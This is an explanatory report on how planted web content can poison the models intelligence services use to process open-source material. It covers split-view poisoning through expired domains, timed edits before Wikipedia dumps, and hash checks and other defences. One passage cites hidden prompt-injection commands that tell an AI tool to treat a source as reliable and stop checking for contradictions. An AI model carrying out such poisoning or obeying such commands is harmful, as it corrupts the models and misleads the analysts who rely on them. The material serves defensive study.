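# Planting content on the web and social media to poison open-source intelligence models

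## What are open-source intelligence models, and where do they get their training data?

Open-source intelligence is intelligence that analysts produce from publicly available material such as news, websites, social media and commercial imagery. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 organisations of the US intelligence community, defines it slightly more broadly. *The INT of First Resort*, ODNI's open-source strategy for the community for 2024 to 2026, includes anything "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that answers a specific intelligence need. This covers data that an agency buys from a broker to meet such a need, but not saved posts that don't help meet one.

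There is far more of this material than people can read. Bajak (2024), in *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, interviewed Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer. He said it was impossible for an open-source analyst to digest everything the CIA collects each day. Images are even harder to keep up with. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, reports a 2022 estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. Intelligence services therefore use machine-learning models for the first pass. The models sort posts by topic, translate them, pick vehicles out of photographs or summarise the day's news. Developers train them on examples, many of which come from the same open web whose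 content the models will later sort.

Data poisoning means placing chosen content in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Poisoning a company's private records would usually take a break-in, while poisoning data scraped from the web may only take publishing something where a scraper will find it. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. However, nearly all poisoning experiments use civilian models and public datasets, so conclusions about an intelligence service's own models rest largely on inference.

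### One post, from platform to model

A pipeline is the series of steps from collecting public data, through filtering, labelling and training, to using the model. In an invented example, someone posts a photograph of army lorries waiting at a level crossing, with a caption that names the town.

The service's software copies the post through the platform's data interface or by scraping the page, or the service buys it from a company that sells social media feeds. It stores the text and picture with the account name and the time. Filtering software then discards much of what the service collects, including duplicates, spam, text in languages outside the task, and text that scores badly on some measure of quality. Because these filters check only whether a post looks like ordinary usable material, the post can pass even if the lorries were never there.

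Next, the post needs a label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as "military movement" or a box around each lorry. Human annotators produce good labels, but they work slowly and cost money. One cheaper method uses the picture's caption as its label, so the person who posted the picture has also written the label. Another uses an existing model to generate labels, which are called pseudo-labels.

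Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its errors on the examples are small. With *n* examples, each made up of an input *xᵢ* and a label *yᵢ*, the standard procedure looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss

(1/*n*) Σ L(*f*(*xᵢ*; θ), *yᵢ*)

where *f* is the model's output and L measures how far that output lies from the label. The lorry post is one term in this sum. Nothing in the formula refers to who wrote the post or why, so unless the developer adds such information, a planted example counts exactly as much as an honest one.

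Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the service runs the model on new posts. Unless the model is updated, it becomes less accurate as slang, vehicles and front lines change. A service may then collect new posts and train again. If the old model labelled some of those posts, its mistakes can carry over into the next version.

Many posts never reach a training set. A service can run an already trained model on the lorry post, show the result to an analyst and archive it, without training anything on it. The post can poison a model only if it is used for training, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it is.

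### The main kinds of model

The simplest open-source intelligence model is the text classifier, which assigns each document to a category, such as relevant or irrelevant, protest or sport, or Ukrainian or Russian. Its training set may hold only a few thousand labelled examples, so a small number of bad ones can make up a noticeable share.

Event coders turn news reports into records of who did what to whom, where and when, and analysts count these records to see whether, say, border clashes are rising. GDELT, a public project that monitors news around the world, publishes such records using a coding scheme named CAMEO, which sorts political events into 20 broad classes, from public statements to mass violence. Older coders match sentences against hand-built dictionaries of actors and verbs, so they have no training data to poison, but a burst of false articles still inflates the counts.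 Newer coders use trained language models, so they are vulnerable to both poisoned training data and inflated counts. If someone trains a forecasting model on inflated counts, the false articles poison that model even though the coder itself is unchanged.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a link from a company to a ship it owns. Software extracts the links from text or imports them from public databases. The graph is closer to a database than to a model, so a false link is a bad record that an editor can find and delete. A false link becomes poisoning when someone trains a model on the graph.

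Image recognisers find objects in photographs, video and satellite pictures. Developers often train or fine-tune them on specialised collections for one task, as CSIS notes of military vision systems. Face recognisers convert each face into a list of numbers and compare that list with those of known people in a gallery, which is separate from the training set. A photograph planted in the gallery under the wrong name leads to a false match but does not change the model. Only a photograph in the training set can alter how the model converts faces into numbers.

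Language models, the newest of these tools in intelligence work, write and summarise text and answer questions about it. They learn in stages, starting with pretraining, a very large training run in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and as a result nobody reads most of it. Fine-tuning is the smaller, later training that adapts the model to a task, such as summarising news in a house style. Many current text classifiers and event coders are pretrained language models with a little fine-tuning, so they have learned from two separate sets of training data.

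Developers often add retrieval to a language model. When a user asks a question, the software looks up documents and includes them with the question in the model's input, without changing the model itself.

### Two routes for planted content

Planted content can reach a service's model through someone else's scraping or through the service's own.

In the first case, the service inherits its training data through a base model that someone else built. A company, university or volunteer project gathers web pages or images into a public dataset, a developer pretrains a base model on it, and the service licenses or downloads the model. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in periodic crawls, supplies training data for many language models. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the content at those addresses can change after the list is published. The service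 never handles the raw pages and usually cannot inspect them, because the leading commercial developers do not publish their training data, and even models with downloadable parameters rarely come with the text they were trained on.

An attacker who relies on inheritance does not need to know anything about the intelligence service, but cannot target it alone. Every customer of the base model gets the same planted behaviour, including many civilians who might notice it. The attacker also cannot control the timing, because a base model's training data end at a cut-off date and the model reaches government users later.

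American agencies depend on ready-made large language models (LLMs). Mulchandani told Bajak that the CIA was evaluating and using "practically all the high-runner LLMs out there", both commercial and open source. The agency was therefore exposed to whatever those models had learned from the web, though this doesn't show that any of them had learned planted content.

The second route is to plant content where the service collects its own data. An attacker has to guess which sites, accounts and search terms the service follows, and in which languages. If the guess is right, the planted content enters a much smaller dataset. Fifty posts are a negligible share of billions of web pages but could be a large part of everything available on an obscure militia or a minor port. However, the service holds the raw material and knows when and where it collected each item, so it can later remove what it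 no longer trusts, which a customer of somebody else's base model cannot do.

If a service fine-tunes a ready-made language model on posts it has scraped, the finished model is open to planted content through both routes.

### What poisoning is not

Three other forms of manipulation look like poisoning from the outside. To distinguish them, we can write a model's output as *f*(*x*, *c*; θ), where *x* is the item or question a user enters, *c* is the documents retrieval adds, and θ is the set of trained parameters, which poisoning changes.

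Someone can fool a finished model by changing its input, *x*, without changing its parameters. For example, they might alter a picture, or paint a pattern on a lorry, so that an image recogniser misses the vehicle. The model still recognises the same lorry without these alterations.

Planting a page for retrieval changes *c*. The false page affects answers until the search step stops finding it, for example because someone has removed it from the index. In the crudest version, called prompt injection, the page contains commands instead of false facts. *When the Source Attacks Back* (Dekens, 2026), a post by a Dutch open-source investigator, gives examples of such commands in hidden text, including one to treat the source as reliable and another to stop looking for contradictions. Dekens points out that the old sequence of source, analyst and assessment now often has an AI tool between the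 source and the analyst, so a source can influence the tool without having to persuade the analyst directly.

Deceiving a human analyst need not involve *f*. A translation model can translate a false post perfectly, and the analyst may still believe the post. Fake personas and recycled photographs were a problem for investigators long before language models.

A planted page can be removed from a retrieval index within hours, but if training on the page has poisoned a model's parameters, they stay that way until someone retrains or replaces the model, even if the author deletes the post or the newspaper corrects the story. One false article can enter a training set, appear in retrieval results and mislead a reader, all in the same month. When a chatbot with web search repeats the article's claim, that alone does not show that anyone poisoned the model. An investigator would have to switch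 off the search and ask again, and even then would need some way to distinguish the article's influence from that of other texts making the same claim.

### The public record on government systems

Published accounts show that American agencies use language models to process open-source material on a large scale. The accounts described here do not establish whether any agency retrains a model on posts or pages it has scraped.

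The best documented system is OSIRIS, which the CIA's Open Source Enterprise built and shares with the rest of the intelligence community. It reached initial operational capability in 2023, according to *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*, an article in the CIA's journal. Bajak reported that thousands of analysts across the community's 18 organisations were using it by May 2024, and Mulchandani named summarising as the agency's main use of language models. Jennifer Ewbank, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024, gives the fullest description of OSIRIS in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024). She explains that a language model summarises open-source reporting that other AI tools have already processed, and that users can question the material through a chatbot. A planted post would therefore pass through at least two layers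 of software before an analyst saw a summary of it.

It is unclear whether this would also change any of that software. Ewbank refers to decades of curated data and to guidance from subject experts, but does not say how the CIA trained the models or whether it retrains them. OSIRIS may rely on retrieval. In 2023, the trade publication Executive Gov reported that Randy Nixon, the director of the Open Source Enterprise, had said while the tool was still in preparation that its answers would come with sources and that analysts would be able to see the originals. Sourced answers are typical of a system that looks up documents. If OSIRIS works that way, a false page could appear in an answer even if no model had been trained on it, but the analyst could at least open the page and judge it.

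In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and planned to put AI "coworkers" in its analysts' software to help with basic tasks, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Eighteen months earlier, Ewbank had stressed that OSIRIS did not write analytic products. *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, is also using AI to help analysts cope with growing volumes of data and recently opened a cyber intelligence centre to make better use of open sources. Neither announcement makes clear what data the models are trained on.

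Maven Smart System is only partly an open-source intelligence tool. It is the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. The software company Palantir builds it, and every regional combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, CSIS reports, citing the journalist Katrina Manson. Besides signals intelligence and documents, the types of source CSIS describes are mostly sensors, such as drone video and radar, which planted web pages do little to affect.

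Maven's language models are more exposed. Up to the time of the CSIS account, they all came from Anthropic, whose model Claude was the first from a leading developer to run on classified networks. CSIS notes that such models train on web text among other sources, so Maven inherits a dependency on that text. During a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude from their work for it, and a senior official promised never again to rely on a single model. Changing suppliers would replace one set of unseen training data with another. Users of Maven's vision models can confirm or correct the labels that the software puts on objects. Corrected labels are commonly used for retraining, but CSIS does not say what happens to Maven's, and it does not address training on scraped data.

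The ODNI strategy warns about the provenance and validity of open-source information and about generative AI's tendency to produce false information, but it does not mention poisoning. A 2024 Associated Press report, published in The Indiana Lawyer as *Takeaways*, did raise the possibility that adversaries could poison generative models.

The one recent incident on the public record is a breach of an unclassified system for open-source analysis, which the CIA and ODNI discovered in November 2026. Starks (2026) confirmed the breach in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* but does not name the system. He describes an intrusion with limited exposure of information, not tampering with training data. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told him that networks of this type are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the public internet. Bernstein also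 thought that the value for an adversary lay in seeing what analysts search for and which topics they track. Without that information, an outsider who wanted to plant content along the second route would have to guess what analysts look for.

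## How can someone change a web dataset after it has been catalogued?

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, each paired with a caption, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from those addresses. LAION-5B, from the non-profit research network LAION, lists more than five billion pictures, which would take up several hundred terabytes if they were included. Republishing other people's photographs also raises privacy and copyright problems, so maintainers publish only the list.

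*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an outsider can change what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it and before someone else downloads it. This is called split-view poisoning. Suppose a dataset lists the address of a picture alongside a caption. When the maintainer visits the address, the server returns a picture that matches the caption. When a developer visits a year later, the server returns a different picture. The developer then trains on the new picture paired with the old caption, and nothing in the list reveals the switch.

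The simplest way to gain control of a catalogued URL is to wait for its domain name to expire. Domains are rented, and if the holder stops paying, anyone can take the domain over and decide what every old address on it returns. Criminals did this with the lapsed domains of defunct banks, among others, long before anyone applied it to training data.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with little money, no unusual skill and no inside knowledge. The attacker reads the published list of web addresses and controls the content at a few of them. They also assume that the maintainer and the developers of the downloading software are honest.

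The attacker cannot add rows, delete rows or change a caption, which limits what they can teach a model. They can't write "apple" under a picture of their choice, but they can search the list for captions that already mention apples and see which of those pictures are hosted on domains that are for sale.

An attacker who rents a domain doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because the domain serves the replacement picture for as long as the attacker pays. But the attack only reaches people who download after the takeover, since copies downloaded earlier contain the original pictures.

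The attack also works only if developers don't check whether the files they receive are the ones the maintainer saw. In 2022 and 2023, developers almost never checked.

### How much of each dataset was for sale

Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets. Three were collections of faces, each labelled with a person's name, and seven paired pictures with captions taken from web pages. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. Older datasets generally had more of their pictures on expired domains:

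| Dataset | Released | Rows | Share on expired domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% |

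Some expired domains are expensive or unavailable because speculators hold them. The researchers therefore calculated how much of each dataset someone could control on a given budget by first buying the domains that hosted the most pictures per dollar. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of every dataset, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 pictures. Earlier poisoning experiments had often needed no more than that share of the training data.

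Even a new dataset can contain expired domains. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses, so some of the earliest domains had time to lapse.

Controlling old addresses matters little if nobody still visits them. To check whether anyone did, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most pictures and three chosen at random, and logged the requests. They received about 15 million a month, most of which had nothing to do with training data. The researchers therefore counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six. Listed pictures also had to make up at least half of its requests to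 those domains. For Conceptual Captions 3M, 64 of the 2,401 addresses that visited each month met these conditions. Many visitors requested pictures in the same arbitrary order as the published list, which supports the count.

Over six months, the team recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses anyone who spreads a download over several IP addresses or uses only part of a list. Developers seldom download the billion-row LAION collections whole, but they often use smaller datasets drawn from them, which contain the same web addresses. The team poisoned nothing, and its servers answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error.

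### What 1,000 replaced pictures did to a model

Earlier researchers had poisoned models of this kind using datasets of about three million pictures, and had let the attacker write the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack still worked on a dataset more than 100 times larger when the attacker could not change the captions. They downloaded LAION-400M, replaced pictures in their own copy and trained a model on it.

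The model was a version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text. It turns a picture *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*) and a piece of text *y* into another list *g*(*y*). Training pulls each picture's numbers towards those of its own caption and pushes them away from those of other captions. The similarity between the two is

s(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) / (‖*f*(*x*)‖ ‖*g*(*y*)‖)

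and to classify a picture, the model picks the label *y* with the highest score. Here it had 1,000 labels to choose from.

To make the model mistake a chosen picture for an apple, the researchers took 1,000 rows that had "apple" in the caption and images hosted on domains that were for sale. They replaced the image in every row with the same unrelated picture. Training went through the dataset 32 times, so the model was trained on that picture with an apple caption 32,000 times. They did the same for nine other labels, choosing domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

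Each set of 1,000 pictures was 0.00025% of the dataset, and the attack succeeded for 60% of the targets. In a parallel test, the team placed ten harmless pictures behind captions that LAION had marked as unsafe, again using 1,000 rows for each. The team wanted to trigger the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which compares a numerical representation of a picture with those of forbidden concepts. This worked for at least 90% of the pictures.

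These rates come from a single model. Training is expensive, so the team ran all twenty attacks at once, and another run might give somewhat different figures. The team also measured only whether the model misread the exact picture they had planted. The experiment does not show that a model poisoned with one photograph of a lorry would misread other photographs of the same lorry.

This suggests a narrow attack on an intelligence service, in which someone prepares a model to misread a particular image that they plan to circulate later. The safety-filter result may be more useful to an attacker. If a pipeline automatically discards pictures the filter flags, a poisoned filter could remove an ordinary news photograph before any analyst saw it. As far as published research shows, nobody has tested either scenario on an intelligence system.

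### The search for real cases

People could have changed datasets this way for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone already had. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images.

Researchers had the original image files for Conceptual Captions 3M, so they could compare them with what the domains later served. Among domains with more than ten pictures, comparing how the pictures looked turned up one suspect domain, owned by a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more, but in both cases the previous owner had let the registration lapse, recovered the domain and re-encoded the pictures.

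LAION-400M was harder to check because only numerical summaries of the original pictures survived. By August 2022, about 183 million of its pictures, spread over 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains, no longer closely matched their summaries. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

This is decent evidence that nobody had carried out a large attack by buying domains, but weaker evidence against small ones. A thousand replaced pictures would be hard to notice among 183 million that had changed for ordinary reasons, and the team examined only a small fraction of the affected domains. They could not have detected an attacker who had owned a site from the start or broken into someone else's, since neither involves a change of ownership. The search ended before the paper made the method widely known.

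### Checking files against a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel of a picture gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches a given hash. A maintainer can therefore publish the hash H(*x*) of each picture alongside its address. The developer's software calculates H(*x′*) for the file it receives and discards it if the hashes differ.

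Checking downloads against stored hashes stops split-view poisoning for any picture that the maintainer hashed before the attack. The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where this standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the past decade.

A hash check also rejects harmless changes, because websites often compress their pictures again, crop them or upload sharper versions. The researchers compared the 3.3 million files downloaded for Conceptual Captions 3M in 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, leaving a third of the original dataset. The team had not found anyone using the attack that the check would block.

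A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks instead of the exact contents of the file. A resized copy gets the same or nearly the same value, so the software can accept any picture whose value is close enough. An attacker can exploit this tolerance by making small adjustments to a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches that of the original. Several research groups have fooled perceptual hashes this way. Carlini and colleagues counted COYO-700M as vulnerable even though it came with perceptual hashes.

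Hashes also can't show whether the original picture was genuine. They show only whether a file has changed since the hash was calculated, so if an attacker replaces a picture before then, the replacement will pass the check.

### What maintainers and tools have done since

The expired-domain figures are now three to four years old, and several datasets have changed since. After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets (four from LAION and the two Conceptual Captions collections) added cryptographic hashes of the images. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but most of their popular download scripts did not check them. Three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

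CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion pictures and captions, includes a hash in each row. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced the list, describes the hash as a "safeguard for data poisoning". Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) report in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that the hosting platform had counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its sister datasets. When they tried to fetch a random sample of 12.8 million pictures in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, though the captions were still in the list. In 19% of the failures, the server had refused access, so a dead link does not always mean that the domain is for sale.

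LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 because researchers at Stanford had found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Its replacement, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion rows and is still a list of links. LAION (2024) explains that it had calculated hashes of the pictures in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. By comparing these with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes, LAION could remove suspect links without opening them.

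LAION assembled the original list in the summer of 2022 and calculated the hashes several months later. Unless it worked from stored copies, any picture that changed in the meantime has a hash that matches the changed version.

Most developers will not benefit from published hashes unless their software checks downloads against them. The most widely used downloader is img2dataset, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged. They added an option that rejects pictures with the wrong hash. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the tool calculates a hash for every picture by default but compares it with the published one only if the user asks. The page recommends the comparison to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected pictures are still good. LAION made its hashes optional for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues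 commented that many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

Researchers still rebuild datasets from old links. In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) recovered 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a list of web addresses and labels for disaster photographs. They wanted to caption the pictures automatically and check the captions against the original labels. Their software checked that each file was complete and was not an error page, and it tried another link when one was dead. They don't describe comparing the files with the originals.

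The new captions often left out things the original annotators had labelled in the picture. Giano and colleagues attribute this to cautious captions and to mistakes by those annotators, which may well be right. But a picture that had changed since someone labelled it would produce the same kind of mismatch, and it is hard to tell the difference without the original files or their hashes.

Publishing the pictures themselves avoids the problem. *TECCI* (2026), a set of test images for picture-editing models, does this with photographs that one of its authors took and released under an open licence. Most maintainers of large collections can't do the same because they don't own the pictures.

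### Which intelligence holdings are exposed

A service that buys an image recogniser trained on a list of links can ask whether the developer checked hashes, but it usually can't verify the answer. Little is publicly known about how services store their own links, so what follows is inferred from how the attack works.

In open-source intelligence, the closest match to such a dataset is a saved collection of links. An analyst might keep a spreadsheet of addresses with notes such as "air-defence launcher, near the railway station". If the analyst's service later downloads the pictures to train a recogniser, the notes become the labels, and whoever controls an address by then can change the picture that its label describes. An outsider would find this harder than with LAION because the spreadsheet is secret. But investigators and research groups also publish collections of annotated links, and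 a service that uses one is as exposed to swapped pictures as anyone else who downloads from it.

An old link can lead to the wrong content even if nobody planned an attack, and datasets of malicious links go out of date especially fast. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on fraudulent text messages, notes that phishing sites often last less than a day. Security companies may then redirect visitors to a harmless page, which a researcher can mistake for the original scam. The review advises against using the links in these datasets to study websites at all.

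A source watchlist, the set of sites that a service's software visits repeatedly, has a related weakness. If a local newspaper closes and its domain lapses, whoever registers the domain next inherits the paper's place on the list, along with any reliability rating an analyst gave it. Hashes can't reveal the takeover because a working news site changes every day, so the service would have to watch for changes of ownership. A new registration date can indicate one, but as the search for real attacks showed, it sometimes means only that the old owner forgot to renew.

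Content that a service archived at the time of collection is safe from split-view poisoning. If the software copied the lorry photograph when it first found the post, later changes to the page don't affect the copy. The crawler for the German Academic Web, an archive of university websites, likewise stores every page it captures. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) turned 26 of the archive's crawls, from 2012 to 2025, into a dataset of 122 million documents. When an address served different text at different times, they kept and linked all the versions, so a user can see that the page changed.

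An archive protects only the content it holds. Software that saves a page's text but keeps its pictures as links leaves those pictures open to replacement. This is partly true of Common Crawl, which stores the pages, but LAION and CommonPool took image addresses from them and had to fetch the pictures separately. An archive also keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied, so a Wikipedia snapshot can preserve a false edit that someone corrected a few minutes later.

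## How can an edit that lasts minutes stay in a training set?

Volunteers undo most malicious edits to Wikipedia within minutes, so an attacker has far less time there than on an expired domain they have bought, where they can serve a false picture for as long as they keep paying for the domain. If developers copied Wikipedia at unpredictable moments, few such edits would reach a training set.

Developers rarely copy Wikipedia's live site, because Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping it. Instead, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes dated copies of the whole encyclopedia, called snapshots or dumps. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a public page just before a scheduled snapshot, so the snapshot keeps the edit even if someone soon corrects the page. The next snapshot will contain the correction, but the old one never changes, so anyone who trains on it gets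 the false text.

How much this attack matters depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues, who also studied this attack, note that Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger text collection.

### Predicting when the dump reaches an article

In 2022, Wikimedia started a dump of English Wikipedia on the 1st and the 20th of each month. The software sorted the articles by ID number and divided them among several parallel jobs, each of which copied its share in order. The whole process took nearly a day, so an attacker planning a brief edit had to know when the dump would reach the article, as well as the date it started.

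The jobs ran at almost the same speed every time, so an article that came up six hours into one dump would come up about six hours into the next. If *s* is the start of the new dump, *s′* the start of the previous one and *c′* the time at which the previous dump copied the article, the new copying time is

*c* ≈ *s* + (*c′* − *s′*)

Wikimedia published the start times but not the time each article was copied. The researchers estimated the copying times from the public edit history, since a dump contains the edits made before an article was copied and lacks those made after. Edits to a single article may be days apart, so they give only a loose range. Edits to neighbouring articles in the same job narrow it, because the software copied the articles one after another.

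Suppose, with invented times, that the dump of 1 June started at 08:00 and copied an article about a port at 14:20, six hours and 20 minutes later. If the next dump starts at 09:00 on 20 June, it should reach the article at about 15:20. Dumps tended to speed up slightly, so suppose it actually copies the article at 15:05. A false edit made at 14:30 and undone at 15:10 stays in the snapshot, although it was on the live page for only 40 minutes. The edit fails if a volunteer undoes it at 14:40, before the dump copies the article, or if it is made at 15:10, after the copy.

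### How often an edit would survive

The researchers' estimates of when the previous dump had copied an article were off by up to 27 minutes on average. Projecting that time onto the next dump added roughly another half hour of error, so an attacker could predict the next copying time to within about an hour.

The team estimated how long an edit might last by searching English Wikipedia edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for reversions (edits that undo an earlier one), which they identified by the wording of their comments. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

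An attacker who edits earlier is less likely to miss the dump but gives volunteers longer to react. The researchers expressed this trade-off as the share of edits that would end up in the snapshot if someone edited every article once, each at the same offset *a* from its predicted copying time:

A(*a*) = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *pᵢ*(*a*)) · *eᵢ*(*a*)

Here *N* is the number of articles, *pᵢ* is the probability that someone undoes the edit before the dump copies article *i*, and *eᵢ* is 1 if the edit comes before the copy and 0 otherwise. The best choice of *a* gave 6.5%, which the researchers describe as the share of English articles an attacker could have poisoned.

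This is much lower than 32% because the calculation deliberately assumes conditions unfavorable to the attacker. The team knew each copying time only to within a range, so it counted an edit as early enough only if it came before the range began, and calculated the edit's chance of surviving until the range ended.

Some of the other assumptions raise the estimate and others lower it. The researchers chose *a* with hindsight, which raises it, but they allowed only one attempt per article, which lowers it because a persistent attacker could restore an edit after each reversion. They made no edits themselves, so the estimate leaves out Wikipedia's bans and limits on how fast an account can edit. These would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia, but would do less to stop someone who needs to change only a few pages about a single port or militia.

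The 6.5% also isn't the overall chance that content an attacker tries to plant ends up in the final training set, because a developer may use a different month's snapshot or filter the article out. The team didn't train a model on edits planted this way, so the study shows how text could get into a dataset but not how it would affect a model trained on it.

Some systems use Wikipedia data without a language model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a database that is built from a Wikipedia snapshot and queried for politicians who were gang members. One small edit could add an innocent person to the results. Such databases may update even less often than the dumps, so the false entry could last for months. The knowledge graphs that intelligence analysts use would have the same weakness if they import Wikipedia data.

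### Why smaller languages are more exposed

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The share of articles open to poisoning ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied. The shares for larger Wikipedias, such as the Spanish and Italian ones, were close to the English share.

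The lowest estimates may understate the risk. When an article gets few edits, the method can place its copying time only within a wide range, which lowers the estimate. The researchers think this explains the very low figures for some small Wikipedias, such as Slovak and Slovenian. They also detected reversions using a limited list of phrases in each language, so comparisons between languages are rough.

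Datasets for smaller languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia because there is less other text. This scarcity also means that planted text from anywhere on the web makes up a larger share of the data. CC-100 is a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues calculated that one megabyte of text added to Common Crawl, if it got through the filters, would make up about 0.001% of the English part of CC-100 but 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) warns that attackers may find it easier to saturate the available text in lower-resource languages.

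Intelligence services read a great deal in languages like Oromo, often using models because few of their staff can read them. Nobody has published a test of frontrunning on a service's translation or classification models, but a service that uses a multilingual model probably depends more on a few lightly checked pages for Oromo than for English, and probably has fewer people who would notice a planted error.

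### Copying in random order, or waiting a day

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order, so that nobody could predict when a particular article's turn would come. They put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If a dump takes 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a one-in-ten chance of being live when the software reaches the article:

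1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 89.5% of articles protected

A fair comparison for the remaining 10.5% is the 32% of reversions that take more than an hour. Against that figure, random order cuts the attacker's chances by about two-thirds. The 6.5% that the researchers thought an attacker could poison without the defence is a less fair comparison, because it is a deliberately low estimate, while the 10.5% is a simple average. Random order would be easy to adopt on English Wikipedia, where a dump already took nearly a day. A small Wikipedia that takes an hour to copy would have to spread the copying over a longer period, because shuffling articles within a single hour barely hides when each one will be copied.

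Random order protects much less if an attacker has several accounts and keeps restoring the edit. An attacker can also use many fake accounts for other purposes, such as posting comments on a large scale.

Alternatively, Wikimedia could take a snapshot of the articles, hold it for a day and apply that day's corrections before releasing it. Of the edits that English Wikipedia's volunteers eventually revert, they catch about 50% within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Waiting a day would therefore cut the vandalism left in the snapshot by a factor of five. Wikimedia should apply only corrections from trusted moderators, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

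Wikimedia uses a shorter delay for its experimental files of recent additions and changes, which leave out the last 12 hours before each run.

Waiting a day does little to protect pages that nobody checks. *spike_T426469_revert_window.md* (xcollazo, 2026), a calculation by a Wikimedia engineer, covers 467 million reverted edits across all of Wikimedia's sites. Only 55% were undone within 48 hours, and 13% lasted more than a year. These figures include honest disagreements and sister projects such as Wiktionary, so they don't contradict the 90% for English Wikipedia. 35% of the reversions came in a later calendar month than the edit. If snapshots were taken at the start of every month, most of those edits would probably have appeared in at least one, even without careful timing.

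Neither defence catches an edit that looks correct. Carlini and colleagues mention gradual changes that affect what a model learns but seem valid to a human reviewer. Giving volunteers more time to review an edit doesn't help if they see no reason to undo it.

### What Wikimedia has changed

The researchers told Wikimedia about the problem before they published, and its staff acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its dump system, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, it decided to publish a new type of export and to produce dumps monthly instead of twice a month, according to an entry in its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). By August 2026, Wikimedia was recommending the new exports on its download page.

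Monthly dumps halve the number of opportunities to frontrun one. They also mean that a poisoned snapshot remains the latest available for longer.

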